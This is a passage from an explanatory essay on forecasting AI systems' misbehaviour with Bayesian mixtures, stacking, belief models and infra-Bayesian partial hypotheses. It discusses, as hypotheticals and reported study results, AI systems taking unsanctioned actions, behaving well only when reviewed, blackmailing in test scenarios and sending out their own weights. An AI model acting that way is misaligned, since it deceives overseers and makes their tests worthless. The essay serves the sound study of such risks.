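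$$P_{\text{mix}}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_H P(H)\,P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid H)$$

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any one of them. Pick the term for the hypothesis H* that forecast best:

$$P_{\text{mix}}(x_1,\dots,x_n) \ge P(H^*)\,P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid H^*)$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the probabilities into log losses and reverses the inequality:

$$\text{loss of the mixture} \;\le\; \text{loss of } H^* + \ln \frac{1}{P(H^*)}$$

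Koolen and de Rooij (2013) derive this bound in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* without assuming anything about what produces the data. The bound therefore holds even if the tests aren't independent, the system changes halfway through, or the system chooses its actions to make the forecasts wrong. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) treats the bound as a fundamental property of Bayesian mixtures.

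Forecasting with a mixture of the hypotheses adds only a small loss compared with using the best one, which the observer can't identify in advance. With two hypotheses at even odds, the extra loss is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many tests the observer runs. With a thousand equally probable hypotheses, it is at most 6.9 nats. In the 200 tests, "misaligned" had the smaller total loss of the two hypotheses, 64.0 nats, and their mixture had a total loss of 64.6.

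But a forecaster with the real rates would have lost only 46.5. The guarantee limits only how much worse the mixture can do than the best hypothesis on the list, however bad that hypothesis is. If the observer continues with equal numbers of both kinds of test, "misaligned" will lose about 0.088 nats more per test than the real rates would. After 10,000 tests, that gap will be nearly 900 nats, although the mixture will have stayed within 0.69 nats of "misaligned" throughout.

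The mixture can't do better than the best hypothesis either, as Koolen and de Rooij point out, because a weighted average is never larger than its largest member. (In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the mixture did beat the hypothesis that was KL-closest to the truth. Some wigglier curve had a still smaller total loss on the data already seen, though nobody could have picked it out beforehand.)

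Koolen and de Rooij's remedy is to add forecasters that switch from one hypothesis to another. If the observer runs all the ordinary tests first and then all the goal-conflict tests, forecasting with "aligned" for the first hundred and "misaligned" for the second would give a loss of only 49.1 nats. She doesn't know in advance when to switch, but only 400 possible forecasters switch at most once in 200 tests. Giving them equal priors adds at most ln 400, or 6.0 nats, to her loss. Her total is then at most 55.1 nats, about 9 less than with either hypothesis alone, although she has added no new rate to the list.

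### Stacking

The observer can also choose the weights in a different way. Bayesian model averaging weights each hypothesis by its posterior probability, which measures how well it forecasts by itself. Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as good as possible. The version in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{k} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

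with weights w_k that are never negative and add up to 1. Here y_i is an observation, y₋ᵢ is all the other data and M_k is one of the models. The method fits each model without the observation it is about to forecast, so that a flexible model gets no credit for memorising the data. "Aligned" and "misaligned" have nothing to fit, so for them the observer simply looks for the mixture with the best log score.

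On the 200 tests, the two methods give very different weights. The last column of the table shows how much higher each forecast's log loss would be than that of the real rates, on further tests split equally between the two kinds of task.

| Method | Weight on "misaligned" | Forecast, ordinary | Forecast, goal-conflict | Extra loss per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 91% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 0.074 |
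| Stacking | 32% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0.021 |
| Separate estimated rates | – | 2.9% | 12.7% | 0.001 |

Stacking predicts behaviour much better than Bayesian model averaging does, and running more tests in the same proportions would leave stacking's weight on "misaligned" near 32%.

But a simple estimate for each kind of task does far better than both weighted forecasts. A company with a 5% limit would reject the system for every task if it used either forecast. With the separate estimates, it would correctly accept the system for ordinary tasks and reject it for goal-conflict tasks. Neither label distinguishes the two contexts, so no fixed weighting of the labels can either. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, notes more generally that weighted averages of the candidates can't reproduce every kind of truth.

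A simulation in the stacking paper shows the same limitation. The researchers drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidate models were bell curves of the same shape centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian model averaging ended up with the curve centred on 3. Stacking combined several curves and forecast better except in extremely small samples, but it never recovered the true curve, because a mixture of bell curves with different centres is wider than any one of them.

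The researchers also added copies of the curve centred on 4 to the list. Each copy brought its own share of the prior, so Bayesian model averaging moved towards 4 and forecast worse, while stacking was unaffected. People could easily make this mistake with accounts of an AI system, by listing several differently worded hypotheses that make the same predictions. If the observer listed "aligned" under ten names and gave all eleven hypotheses equal priors, the weight on "misaligned" would fall from 91% to 50%. (A careful Bayesian would split one share of the prior among the ten names, but she would have to notice that they are equivalent.)

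*A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* reports other work in which stacking was more robust than Bayesian model averaging, possibly because it uses cross-validation. But stacking is weak in small samples, especially when every result is the same. After a single clean test, the mixture with the best log score puts 100% of its weight on "aligned", because that hypothesis gave a clean result a probability of 99% and the alternative gave it 80%. Another thousand clean tests wouldn't change that weight. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a post on Gelman's blog, advises against trusting stacking in such cases, although its author generally recommends the method.

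### One number for sixteen answers

Every forecast so far has been of a rate. A forecaster can also test whether a psychological idea helps with prediction. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one number, which they interpret as a system's degree of belief in an event, is enough to predict the system's answers to many different questions about that event.

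The study used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, a language model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the description of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

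For every case, the researchers asked for 16 separate outputs. Three were assessments of probability: a number, a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between five ranges. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came without further guidance, and the other 12 presented four decision problems in three equivalent ways. For example, these instructions should all lead to the same choice:

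- screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%
- treat missing a sick patient as twice as bad as screening a healthy one
- accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case has a hidden belief z between 0 and 1. The probability of a yes-or-no decision a_j depends on the belief through

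$$\ln \frac{P(a_j = 1 \mid z)}{P(a_j = 0 \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln \frac{z}{1-z}$$

where α_j and β_j are fixed for each question and β_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more probable. Once z is fixed, the 16 outputs are independent. If a system's answers depended on something else that affected several of them, the model would forecast badly.

The researchers tested this on a fifth of the cases, which they had held back. They inferred the belief from the three probability assessments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the assessments. For highly capable systems, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable systems scored much lower.

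The researchers also tried harder transfers. They fitted the model to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted the third, fitted it to two kinds of case and predicted the remaining kind, or did both at once. For the most capable systems, a measure similar to the concordance index stayed close to 1, and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Predictions for weaker systems lost much more accuracy. Those systems also tended to react to the presentation, often needing a stronger belief to act when the question was about a bet, for example. That effect largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest system the researchers examined.

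The simplest way to measure the belief was to ask the system for a probability. For the best systems, that single answer provided over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is consistent with the finding that systems describe their own personalities badly. A probability that a patient is ill is a judgment about the patient, which may be much easier to report than the system's own disposition.

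A language model probably doesn't literally store one number for each patient and use it for every answer. But when Smolin and Wilder allowed a second hidden number, or a more flexible relationship between belief and action, the predictions hardly changed. By Dawid's standard, assuming a single belief is a good way to forecast the system's behaviour, whatever is happening inside it.

It is less clear whether the belief belongs to the system or only to a single run. The researchers had two of the systems reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. An observer can therefore apply a belief inferred from one run to another run of the same system, but usually with less accuracy.

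These results support forecasting from beliefs much more than forecasting from goals. In most of the decisions, the instructions told the system what to value, so the researchers didn't have to infer it. Each decision was a single answer with no later consequences. Even when the researchers transferred the model to a new kind of case, they inferred each belief from the system's other answers about the same patient, player or experiment. Someone forecasting what a system will do after release wouldn't usually have those answers.

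### Forecasting behaviour in new environments

A researcher behind *Propensity Inference* has proposed a similar standard for research on misaligned behaviour. An investigator would study a system in some environments, forecast the main features of its behaviour in others she had held back, and measure her success by the accuracy of the forecasts. She could forecast with ordinary statistical models, language models that pick out relevant features of each environment, language models trained to forecast directly, or methods that read the system's internal activity.

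The proposal responds to a recurring argument about demonstrations of bad behaviour. A language model blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario is good evidence that its training did not reliably prevent such actions. But people still disagree about whether the system was pursuing a goal, playing a role or doing something else, and the experiment usually isn't designed to distinguish between these. They rarely state their accounts of the system's decision-making precisely enough to test. A forecasting contest would force them to do so, and anybody could see which accounts were improving. The researcher says *Propensity Inference* itself falls short of this standard, partly because environments took so much work to build.

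GPT-5's results in that study show how difficult such a contest could be. It took no unsanctioned actions in ten environments, but took them in 30% of samples in the eleventh. Suppose a forecaster had seen only the 5,309 samples from the first ten environments and treated each as an independent draw at one unknown rate. Starting from a uniform prior, it would have forecast a rate of about 0.02% in the eleventh. If it had not updated that forecast, its average log loss there would have been 2.57 nats per sample, compared with 0.69 for a constant forecast of 50%. A forecaster also has to predict failures caused by confusion about the task, if they will happen in use too.

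This forecaster failed because its many samples came from only ten environments, which gave it almost no information about how environments differ. It could have described its uncertainty better by counting environments instead of samples. The same choice matters when estimating the risk of something that has never happened.

### Actions that never appear in tests

Suppose a system has a constant probability p of taking a severe action on each task, and the observer sees none in n tests. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rate at which it falls to 5% is

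$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the "rule of three", an observer who sees no severe actions in 1,000 tests can exclude rates of severe action above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If a company then uses the system for a million tasks, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 severe actions. She would need about 3 million tests without a severe action to exclude rates above one in a million.

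The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If some environments produce failures and others don't, ten environments without failures only rule out a share of failure-producing environments above 26%, however many samples each contains. An eleventh environment with a 30% failure rate should therefore not have been very surprising.

Bayesian forecasts have the same problem, because they depend heavily on the prior when the data contain no severe actions. After 1,000 clean tests, an observer who started with a uniform prior over the rate of severe actions expects about 1,000 of them in a million tasks. Another observer initially gives a 50% chance that the system never takes such actions and spreads the rest evenly over all rates. After the same tests, she expects about one in a million tasks. The post on Gelman's blog gives the example of a rare disease that nobody in a sample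 of several hundred people has. Without good prior information, it's impossible to say how close to zero the disease's frequency is.

An observer needs far fewer tests to see a rare behaviour if she knows which tasks prompt it. Suppose the system takes severe actions on 5% of tasks of a certain kind and never on others, and that only one task in 10,000 is of that kind. The overall rate is 5 in a million, so she would need about 600,000 randomly chosen tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a severe action. If she creates tasks of the right kind, she needs only 59 for the same chance. But she has to guess what kind to create. If she hasn't yet seen a severe action, her records of past behaviour don't help her guess, though an idea of what the system is trying to achieve might.

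### When two motives fit the same record

The most serious objection to forecasting alone is that systems with the same record may behave differently in unusual cases. Suppose a system takes unsanctioned actions on 2% of tasks when it believes a human will review its work. If it broadly shares the user's aims and sometimes makes mistakes, we would expect the same rate without review. If it behaves well because it expects the review, the rate without review might be, say, 40%.

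As long as every test includes a review, the two accounts make the same forecasts and receive the same scores. If the observer starts with 90% on the first account and 10% on the second, she'll still have those weights after a million reviewed tasks. Her forecast for the first task without review will be

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 5.8\%$$

That forecast depends entirely on the prior. A forecaster that only counts past actions does no better, because it must either treat the new task like the old ones and forecast 2%, which implicitly accepts the first account, or make no forecast.

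The log loss guarantee still holds. If the second account is right, the observer's mixture will lose at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, more than that account over any number of unreviewed tasks. A single unsanctioned action would raise the second account's weight from 10% to 69%, so she would learn quickly. But the guarantee limits only her log loss, not the damage from that action. If the action is to send the system's own model weights to an outside server, learning from the first occurrence may be too late.

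Forecasting in situations nobody has tested therefore seems to require some account of motives, or of whatever else makes the two systems differ. The observer can treat such an account as another forecaster, alongside the running estimates and the rules of thumb, and give it weight if it forecasts well in environments she held back. This fits the pragmatic view of beliefs and goals that Smith and colleagues borrow from Dennett. Smolin and Wilder discuss a similar position, interpretationism, without claiming that it is correct, and the observer doesn't need it to be. She can use the second account to forecast a rate of 40% without deciding whether the system "really" fears the review.

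This reply answers the complaint that goals are too poorly defined to appear in a forecast. The problem of extrapolation remains, because the two accounts have the same score so far and calling them devices doesn't help her choose between them. A device that has succeeded in many held-out environments deserves more trust in a new one than a device that has succeeded in none. But if all those environments included a review, its success is weak evidence about what happens without one.

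She can use the accounts to find an easy test for which they predict different results. For instance, she could give the system harmless tasks and tell it truthfully that nobody will review the results individually, while software counts the unsanctioned actions. Each clean result would then favour the first account by 0.98 to 0.60, and ten in a row would multiply its odds by about 135. But if the system doesn't believe her, both accounts predict a rate of 2%, and ten clean results leave the odds at 9 to 1.

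## Can a hypothesis about only part of the behaviour be true?

However many reviewed tasks the observer watches, her forecast for the first task without review comes from her prior. She could instead make no forecast for such tasks, but a complete hypothesis must assign probabilities to all of the system's behaviour, and it is false if any of them is wrong. A partial hypothesis constrains some of the behaviour and leaves the rest open. For example, "The system takes an unsanctioned action on at most 5% of ordinary tasks" is true in the two-context example, where the real rate is 2%, and it would stay true whatever the system did on goal-conflict tasks.

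The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built a theory of learning and choice, called infra-Bayesianism, on hypotheses of this kind. In their field, reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers in the field call a problem realizable if one of the learner's hypotheses describes its environment exactly, and they call misspecification non-realizability. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider realizability unrealistic for anything that acts in the physical world, because an exact description of that world would be far too large for the learner to handle.

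Other learners make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy is on a certain list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it, so a player who adopts such a strategy is using one the other never considered.

### A sequence with a rule for half its bits

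On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained the idea with an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. The even-numbered bits are always 0, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no computer could generate.

A Bayesian with complete hypotheses can fail to learn even the simple half of the behaviour. Suppose one of her two hypotheses is that every bit is 0 with probability 99%, and the other is that every bit is a fair coin toss. If the even bits are all 0 and about half of the odd bits are 1, the 99% hypothesis has an average log score of −2.32 per pair of bits, and the coin-toss hypothesis has −1.39. The posterior therefore concentrates on the coin-toss hypothesis, and she keeps forecasting the even bits at 50%, although the 99% hypothesis predicts them almost perfectly.

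The Bayesian could add the hypothesis that the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are coin tosses. This helps here, but it can still lose to a hypothesis that predicts the odd bits well and the even bits badly. Kosoy's explanation is that a Bayesian can calculate only with fairly simple distributions, so the Bayesian is certain from the start that the whole world is that simple. Averaging over many possibilities for the odd bits doesn't avoid this, because the average is itself a specific forecast. The partial hypothesis "the even bits are 0" makes no forecast of the odd bits, so they can't count against it.

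### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

Formally, a partial hypothesis is a set containing every probability distribution that satisfies its constraint. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it, and closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. Kosoy and Pathak call such a set a credal set, which is the philosopher Isaac Levi's term. With only two possible outcomes, the set is an interval of probabilities for one of them, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

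Write p_o for the rate of unsanctioned actions on ordinary tasks and p_c for the rate on goal-conflict tasks. The partial hypothesis with the 5% limit is then

$$\Psi = \{(p_o, p_c) : 0 \le p_o \le 0.05,\; 0 \le p_c \le 1\}$$

The real rates, 2% and 12%, lie inside this set. The observer's list can therefore include a true hypothesis, which makes her problem M-closed, even though she can't describe the whole system.

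She can also get some evidence for the limit. If the rate on ordinary tasks were constant at 5% or more, 200 tests would produce 4 or fewer unsanctioned actions at most about 3% of the time.

Appel and Kosoy point out that several partial hypotheses can be true at once. If a rate is "at most 5%", it is also "at most 10%", so Bayes' rule can't simply divide a probability of 1 among such hypotheses. A partial hypothesis also doesn't give a single likelihood. Even if the rate is constant, the probability of getting 4 in 200 under "at most 5%" could be anywhere from 0 to about 20%.

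Appel and Kosoy count a partial hypothesis as true only if the distribution stays inside the set at every step, given everything that has happened so far. The rate may change from task to task, even in response to the learner's earlier choices, as long as it stays within the permitted range. If it jumps to 30%, outside that range, whenever the user mentions money, the hypothesis is false even if the long-run average is 2%.

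### The worst-case decision rule

To choose an action, the learner works out the expected value of each option under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

Here f is the value of the outcome and μ is a distribution in the set. The learner then picks the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Economists used this maximin rule long before infra-Bayesianism, for situations where people have no basis for assigning probabilities (Knightian uncertainty). Kosoy and Pathak note that the rule follows from natural axioms about preferences.

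Suppose a company gains 10 from each task the system does and loses 100 from each unsanctioned action. If the system takes p unsanctioned actions per task on average, a task is worth 10 − 100p on average. The company can also withhold the task, which is worth 0.

| | Ordinary task | Goal-conflict task |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the partial hypothesis allows | 0% to 5% | 0% to 100% |
| Worst-case expected value | +5 | −90 |
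| Decision | Use the system | Withhold the task |
| Real expected value | +8 | −2 |

Both decisions are right. A company that relied on "aligned", with its rate of 1%, would expect +9 from every task and use the system for all of them. If it relied on "misaligned", it would expect −10 and use the system for none.

Under the rule, the company judges tasks by the worst average result the hypothesis allows, rather than the worst single result. Any ordinary task could end in an unsanctioned action and a net loss of 90, but the hypothesis limits how often that happens. It sets no limit for goal-conflict tasks, so the company would have refused them even if the real rate of unsanctioned actions had been 1%, and it was partly luck that refusing was correct at the real rate of 12%.

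If the 5% limit is false, the guarantee no longer holds. At a real rate of 8%, an ordinary task is worth +2 on average, so the company is still right to use the system but gains less than the promised minimum. At 15%, the company loses an average of 5 per task, so over 1,000 tasks it loses about 5,000 instead of gaining at least 5,000 as expected. The worst-case rule doesn't protect against this, because it covers only distributions that satisfy the limit.

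Ordinary testing would expose an error of that size. If the rate is 15%, the observer expects 30 unsanctioned actions in 200 tests, and no distribution that satisfies the limit gives more than a 1 in 10 million chance of seeing 30 or more. But reviewed tests can't expose a system that behaves well only under review. If its rate without review is 40%, each unreviewed task loses 30 on average. An observer who has seen only reviewed tasks should therefore limit her hypothesis to those and make no claim about unreviewed ones. The worst case for an unreviewed task is then −90, so the company won't give the system one.

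### How updating can upset a plan

*Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains two problems with the obvious way to update a set of distributions after an observation, which is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately.

One problem with updating each distribution in the set separately is that the set loses information about which distributions predicted the observation well. Suppose the set contains "aligned" and "misaligned", and the system takes an unsanctioned action to which "misaligned" gave twenty times the probability that "aligned" did. After separate updating, both remain in the set with the same standing as before.

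The learner may also abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose each task is equally likely to be ordinary or goal-conflict, and the company can't assign probabilities to two accounts of the system.

| | Value of an ordinary task | Value of a goal-conflict task | Average if the system does both kinds | Average if it does only ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | +9 | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
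| Account B | +1 | +4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Before any task arrives, the best plan is to use the system for both ordinary and goal-conflict tasks, which guarantees an average of 2.5. Using it only for ordinary tasks guarantees 0.5. Including the goal-conflict tasks raises the guarantee because they yield a gain under the account that makes ordinary tasks nearly worthless.

Then a goal-conflict task arrives. Both accounts gave this a probability of one half, so updating them separately leaves both in place. The worst case is now −2 if the company uses the system and 0 if it withholds the task, so it withholds the task. If it does this every time, it abandons its own best plan for one that guarantees only 0.5, even though it has learned nothing unexpected.

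Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by attaching two numbers to each distribution: a scale λ, which records how well the distribution predicted what happened, and an offset b, which records the value it assigned to the branches that did not occur. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the value of such an object as

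$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

and the update, before a final rescaling, as

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

L is 1 on the branches compatible with the observation and 0 on the others, and g gives the value of each complete course of events. So μ((1 − L)g) is the expected value from the branches the observation has ruled out, and the update adds it to the offset.

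In the example, both scales become ½, and the offset is ½ × 9 = 4.5 for account A and ½ × 1 = 0.5 for account B. Using the system for the goal-conflict task is now worth ½ × (−2) + 4.5 = 3.5 under A and ½ × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5 under B. Withholding it is worth 4.5 under A and 0.5 under B. The worst case is 2.5 for using the system and 0.5 for withholding it, so the company keeps its plan.

The scale alone isn't enough, because shrinking an account that predicted the observation badly also shrinks the gains expected under it. This can make the account look like the worst case and give it more influence. The offset corrects for this.

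When the set contains a single distribution, the procedure is the same as ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this for their program on four simple gambling problems, where it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian.

To calculate the offset, however, the learner must know what it would have gained in situations that did not arise, and adamShimi notes that the theory doesn't make this calculation any easier. The offset also depends on what the learner values, so two companies with different aims can update differently on the same observation. Vassend argued that aims affect rational credences in false hypotheses, and here they are part of the updating rule itself.

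### What the theorems guarantee

With a whole class of partial hypotheses, the learner doesn't know which are true. The theorems limit its regret, which is how much less it earns than it could have guaranteed by knowing a true one. Over T rounds,

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where r_t is the reward in round t and V* is the best worst-case value under the true partial hypothesis. An imaginary adversary picks the distribution in each round, from within the true set, and can take the learner's past choices into account. A class is learnable if some strategy makes the average regret per round shrink to zero, whichever hypothesis in the class is true.

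If several partial hypotheses are true, the learner does at least about as well as the most favourable one implies. In the company's case, suppose the class contains both "at most 5%" and "at most 3%" for ordinary tasks. Both are true, so in the long run the company can count on about +7 per ordinary task instead of +5. The log loss guarantee for Bayesian mixtures holds even if every hypothesis is false, but it limits only the forecaster's score. This guarantee limits what the learner loses in practice, provided that at least one partial hypothesis is true.

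In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved bounds of this kind for a repeated choice among options with unknown credal sets. For a broad class of such problems, the bound on regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the bound is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Appel and Kosoy improved how the bound depends on the dimension of the hypothesis class. They also proved a √T bound for reinforcement learning in repeated episodes with a finite number of states, where the earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Neither result came with a fast algorithm.

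The newest bound, published by Kosoy and Pathak in October 2026, covers a linear special case in which options and outcomes are points in a ball and each hypothesis fixes some linear relations between the option and the average outcome. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Its regret is about √T, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do much better, because this case includes a standard problem for which regret is known to be at least about √T.

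Their learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible. The estimate starts too narrow, which makes it optimistic. The learner chooses the option that looks best after a pessimistic calculation within the estimate, with a penalty for outcomes outside it, and repeats that option until the average outcome has strayed too far. It then widens the estimate and chooses again, which happens only about log T times. It may never discover the full set of possibilities, but it doesn't need to know about those the adversary never uses. (The authors report that GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound from T^(2/3) to √T.)

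These guarantees assume that the learner can recover from some mistakes. In a bandit problem, a bad choice reduces the reward in only one round. If an early mistake can do permanent damage, there may be no strategy with low regret, because the learner can't find out which action is ruinous without taking it.

### From a learner's environment to an AI system

Kosoy and Appel built the theory for a learner trying to understand its environment. Using it to judge an AI system is an extension, in which the company is the learner and the AI system is the environment. The company acts by handing over a task, and the outcome is what the system does with it.

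No published work appears to make this extension in full. Kosoy and Pathak come closest in their introduction, which describes AIs that try to act in their users' interests when each side has only partial information about the other's behaviour and goals. Their theorems don't cover that situation, but they present their work as a small step towards it. The roles are reversed in an example from Appel and Kosoy, where a household robot can use ordinary probabilities to describe how objects move, but needs a set of distributions to describe the people around it.

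The assumption of an adversary fits an AI system better than it fits a slot machine. A system that recognises tests, or adapts to how closely people watch it, may choose its behaviour based on what has happened so far. The theorems allow for this as long as the behaviour stays within the set. But if a system behaves well in tests in order to misbehave later, a limit derived from those tests would be false and the guarantee would not apply.

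### Too much pessimism

Planning for the worst reduces reward when the worst doesn't happen. Aryal and colleagues measured this loss with a choice between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of giving −1,000, which it didn't have in a "safe" world. The Bayesian learner had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian learner treated "safe" and "risky" as possibilities without probabilities, and used ordinary probabilities only for which arm was better.

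| Share of risky worlds | Learner | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on "risky" | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on "risky" | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on "risky" | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Pessimism prevented most of the damage from a badly wrong prior, but when nearly all worlds were safe it led to about a hundred times as much regret as a correct prior. The comparison also somewhat favours the infra-Bayesian learner, because the Bayesian's prior had to be very wrong before she did worse. The published regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of disaster per pull. At that rate, a Bayesian who knew which arm was better would avoid that arm whenever she assigned "risky" a probability above about 4%.

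In another of their experiments, the chance of a reward could vary between 30% and 70% on one arm and between 40% and 80% on the other. The infra-Bayesian learner always chose the second arm, and would have kept choosing it however often the first gave more reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. If the chances were constant, though, never switching would be a serious mistake.

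Kosoy's answer to the charge of pessimism is that a learner normally has many partial hypotheses, with a prior over them. As she told AXRP, this works like ordinary Bayesianism except that each hypothesis is a convex set. The learner assumes the worst only within each set and averages across sets. For goal-conflict tasks, suppose the company puts a weight w on "at most 5%" and the rest on "anything could happen". The value of using the system is then

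$$5w - 90(1-w)$$

which is positive once w exceeds about 95%. A hypothesis under which every option is equally disastrous has no effect on the choice, because it lowers the value of all of them by the same amount.

A prior reduces the pessimism, but the company again faces the problem of choosing one. If it put 96% weight on the hypothesis that the rate is at most 5%, it would use the system for goal-conflict tasks and lose 2 on each, because the real rate is 12%.

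### Which partial hypotheses should be on the list?

Two true partial hypotheses can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose 5% of the company's tasks involve goal conflict. The system's overall rate is then 2.5%, so "at most 5% of all tasks in this mix" is true. "At most 5% of ordinary tasks" is also true. The table gives averages per task received, counting withheld tasks as 0.

| | Use the system for all tasks | Use it for ordinary tasks only |
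|---|---|---|
| Worst case if at most 5% of ordinary tasks go wrong | +0.25 | +4.75 |
| Worst case if at most 5% of all tasks go wrong | +5 | +4.5 |
| Real value | +7.5 | +7.6 |

The company withholds the goal-conflict tasks if it uses the limit on ordinary tasks, but accepts them if it uses the overall limit, because that limit covers whatever happens on these rare tasks. Both limits are true, but only the one on ordinary tasks leads to the better choice. The overall limit may no longer be true if the company later receives a different mix of tasks.

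A guaranteed minimum also allows a company to keep earning less than it could. Suppose half of the tasks involve goal conflict and the only hypothesis in the class is the 5% limit on ordinary tasks. Withholding the goal-conflict tasks guarantees 2.5 per task received. If the company uses the system for everything, it earns 3. That exceeds 2.5, so the company has no regret in the theory's sense, although it would have earned 4 by withholding the goal-conflict tasks. Because the system does better on ordinary tasks than the hypothesis guarantees, the company can lose part of the difference for ever without contradicting the theorem.

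In reply to a similar objection, Kosoy has said that a natural learning algorithm follows the policy that is best under some hypothesis that still looks plausible, so it would waste the surplus only if that policy did. She also suspects that some of the waste is unavoidable, because a learner with a rich list of hypotheses can never be sure that a seemingly bad action has no hidden benefit. A more detailed list helps, because if it includes the true limit of 3%, the guaranteed value rises to 3.5, and a company that earns only 3 then has a regret that grows with every task.

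### Computational cost

A more detailed list is harder to compute with. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small changes to their linear case make the problem NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all the ways of dividing probability among a fixed number of categories. A simplex would be the natural shape for outcomes such as "clean", "minor" and "severe". In most of their hard cases, finding the best option is difficult even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. They also construct a case where finding the best option is easy for someone who knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

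The paper presents these limits as open problems, along with the question of which other classes have enough structure for fast learning. Aryal and colleagues likewise restrict their program to small sets of hypotheses and decisions without lasting consequences, and say that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

Computation is much less of an obstacle for a company with a few fixed options. Kosoy and Pathak point out that with a finite number of arms, the problem reduces to a well-studied one that a standard algorithm, Exp3, solves quickly with a regret of about √T. But Exp3 learns by trying every arm, so the company would have to hand over some goal-conflict tasks to find out how much it loses on them.
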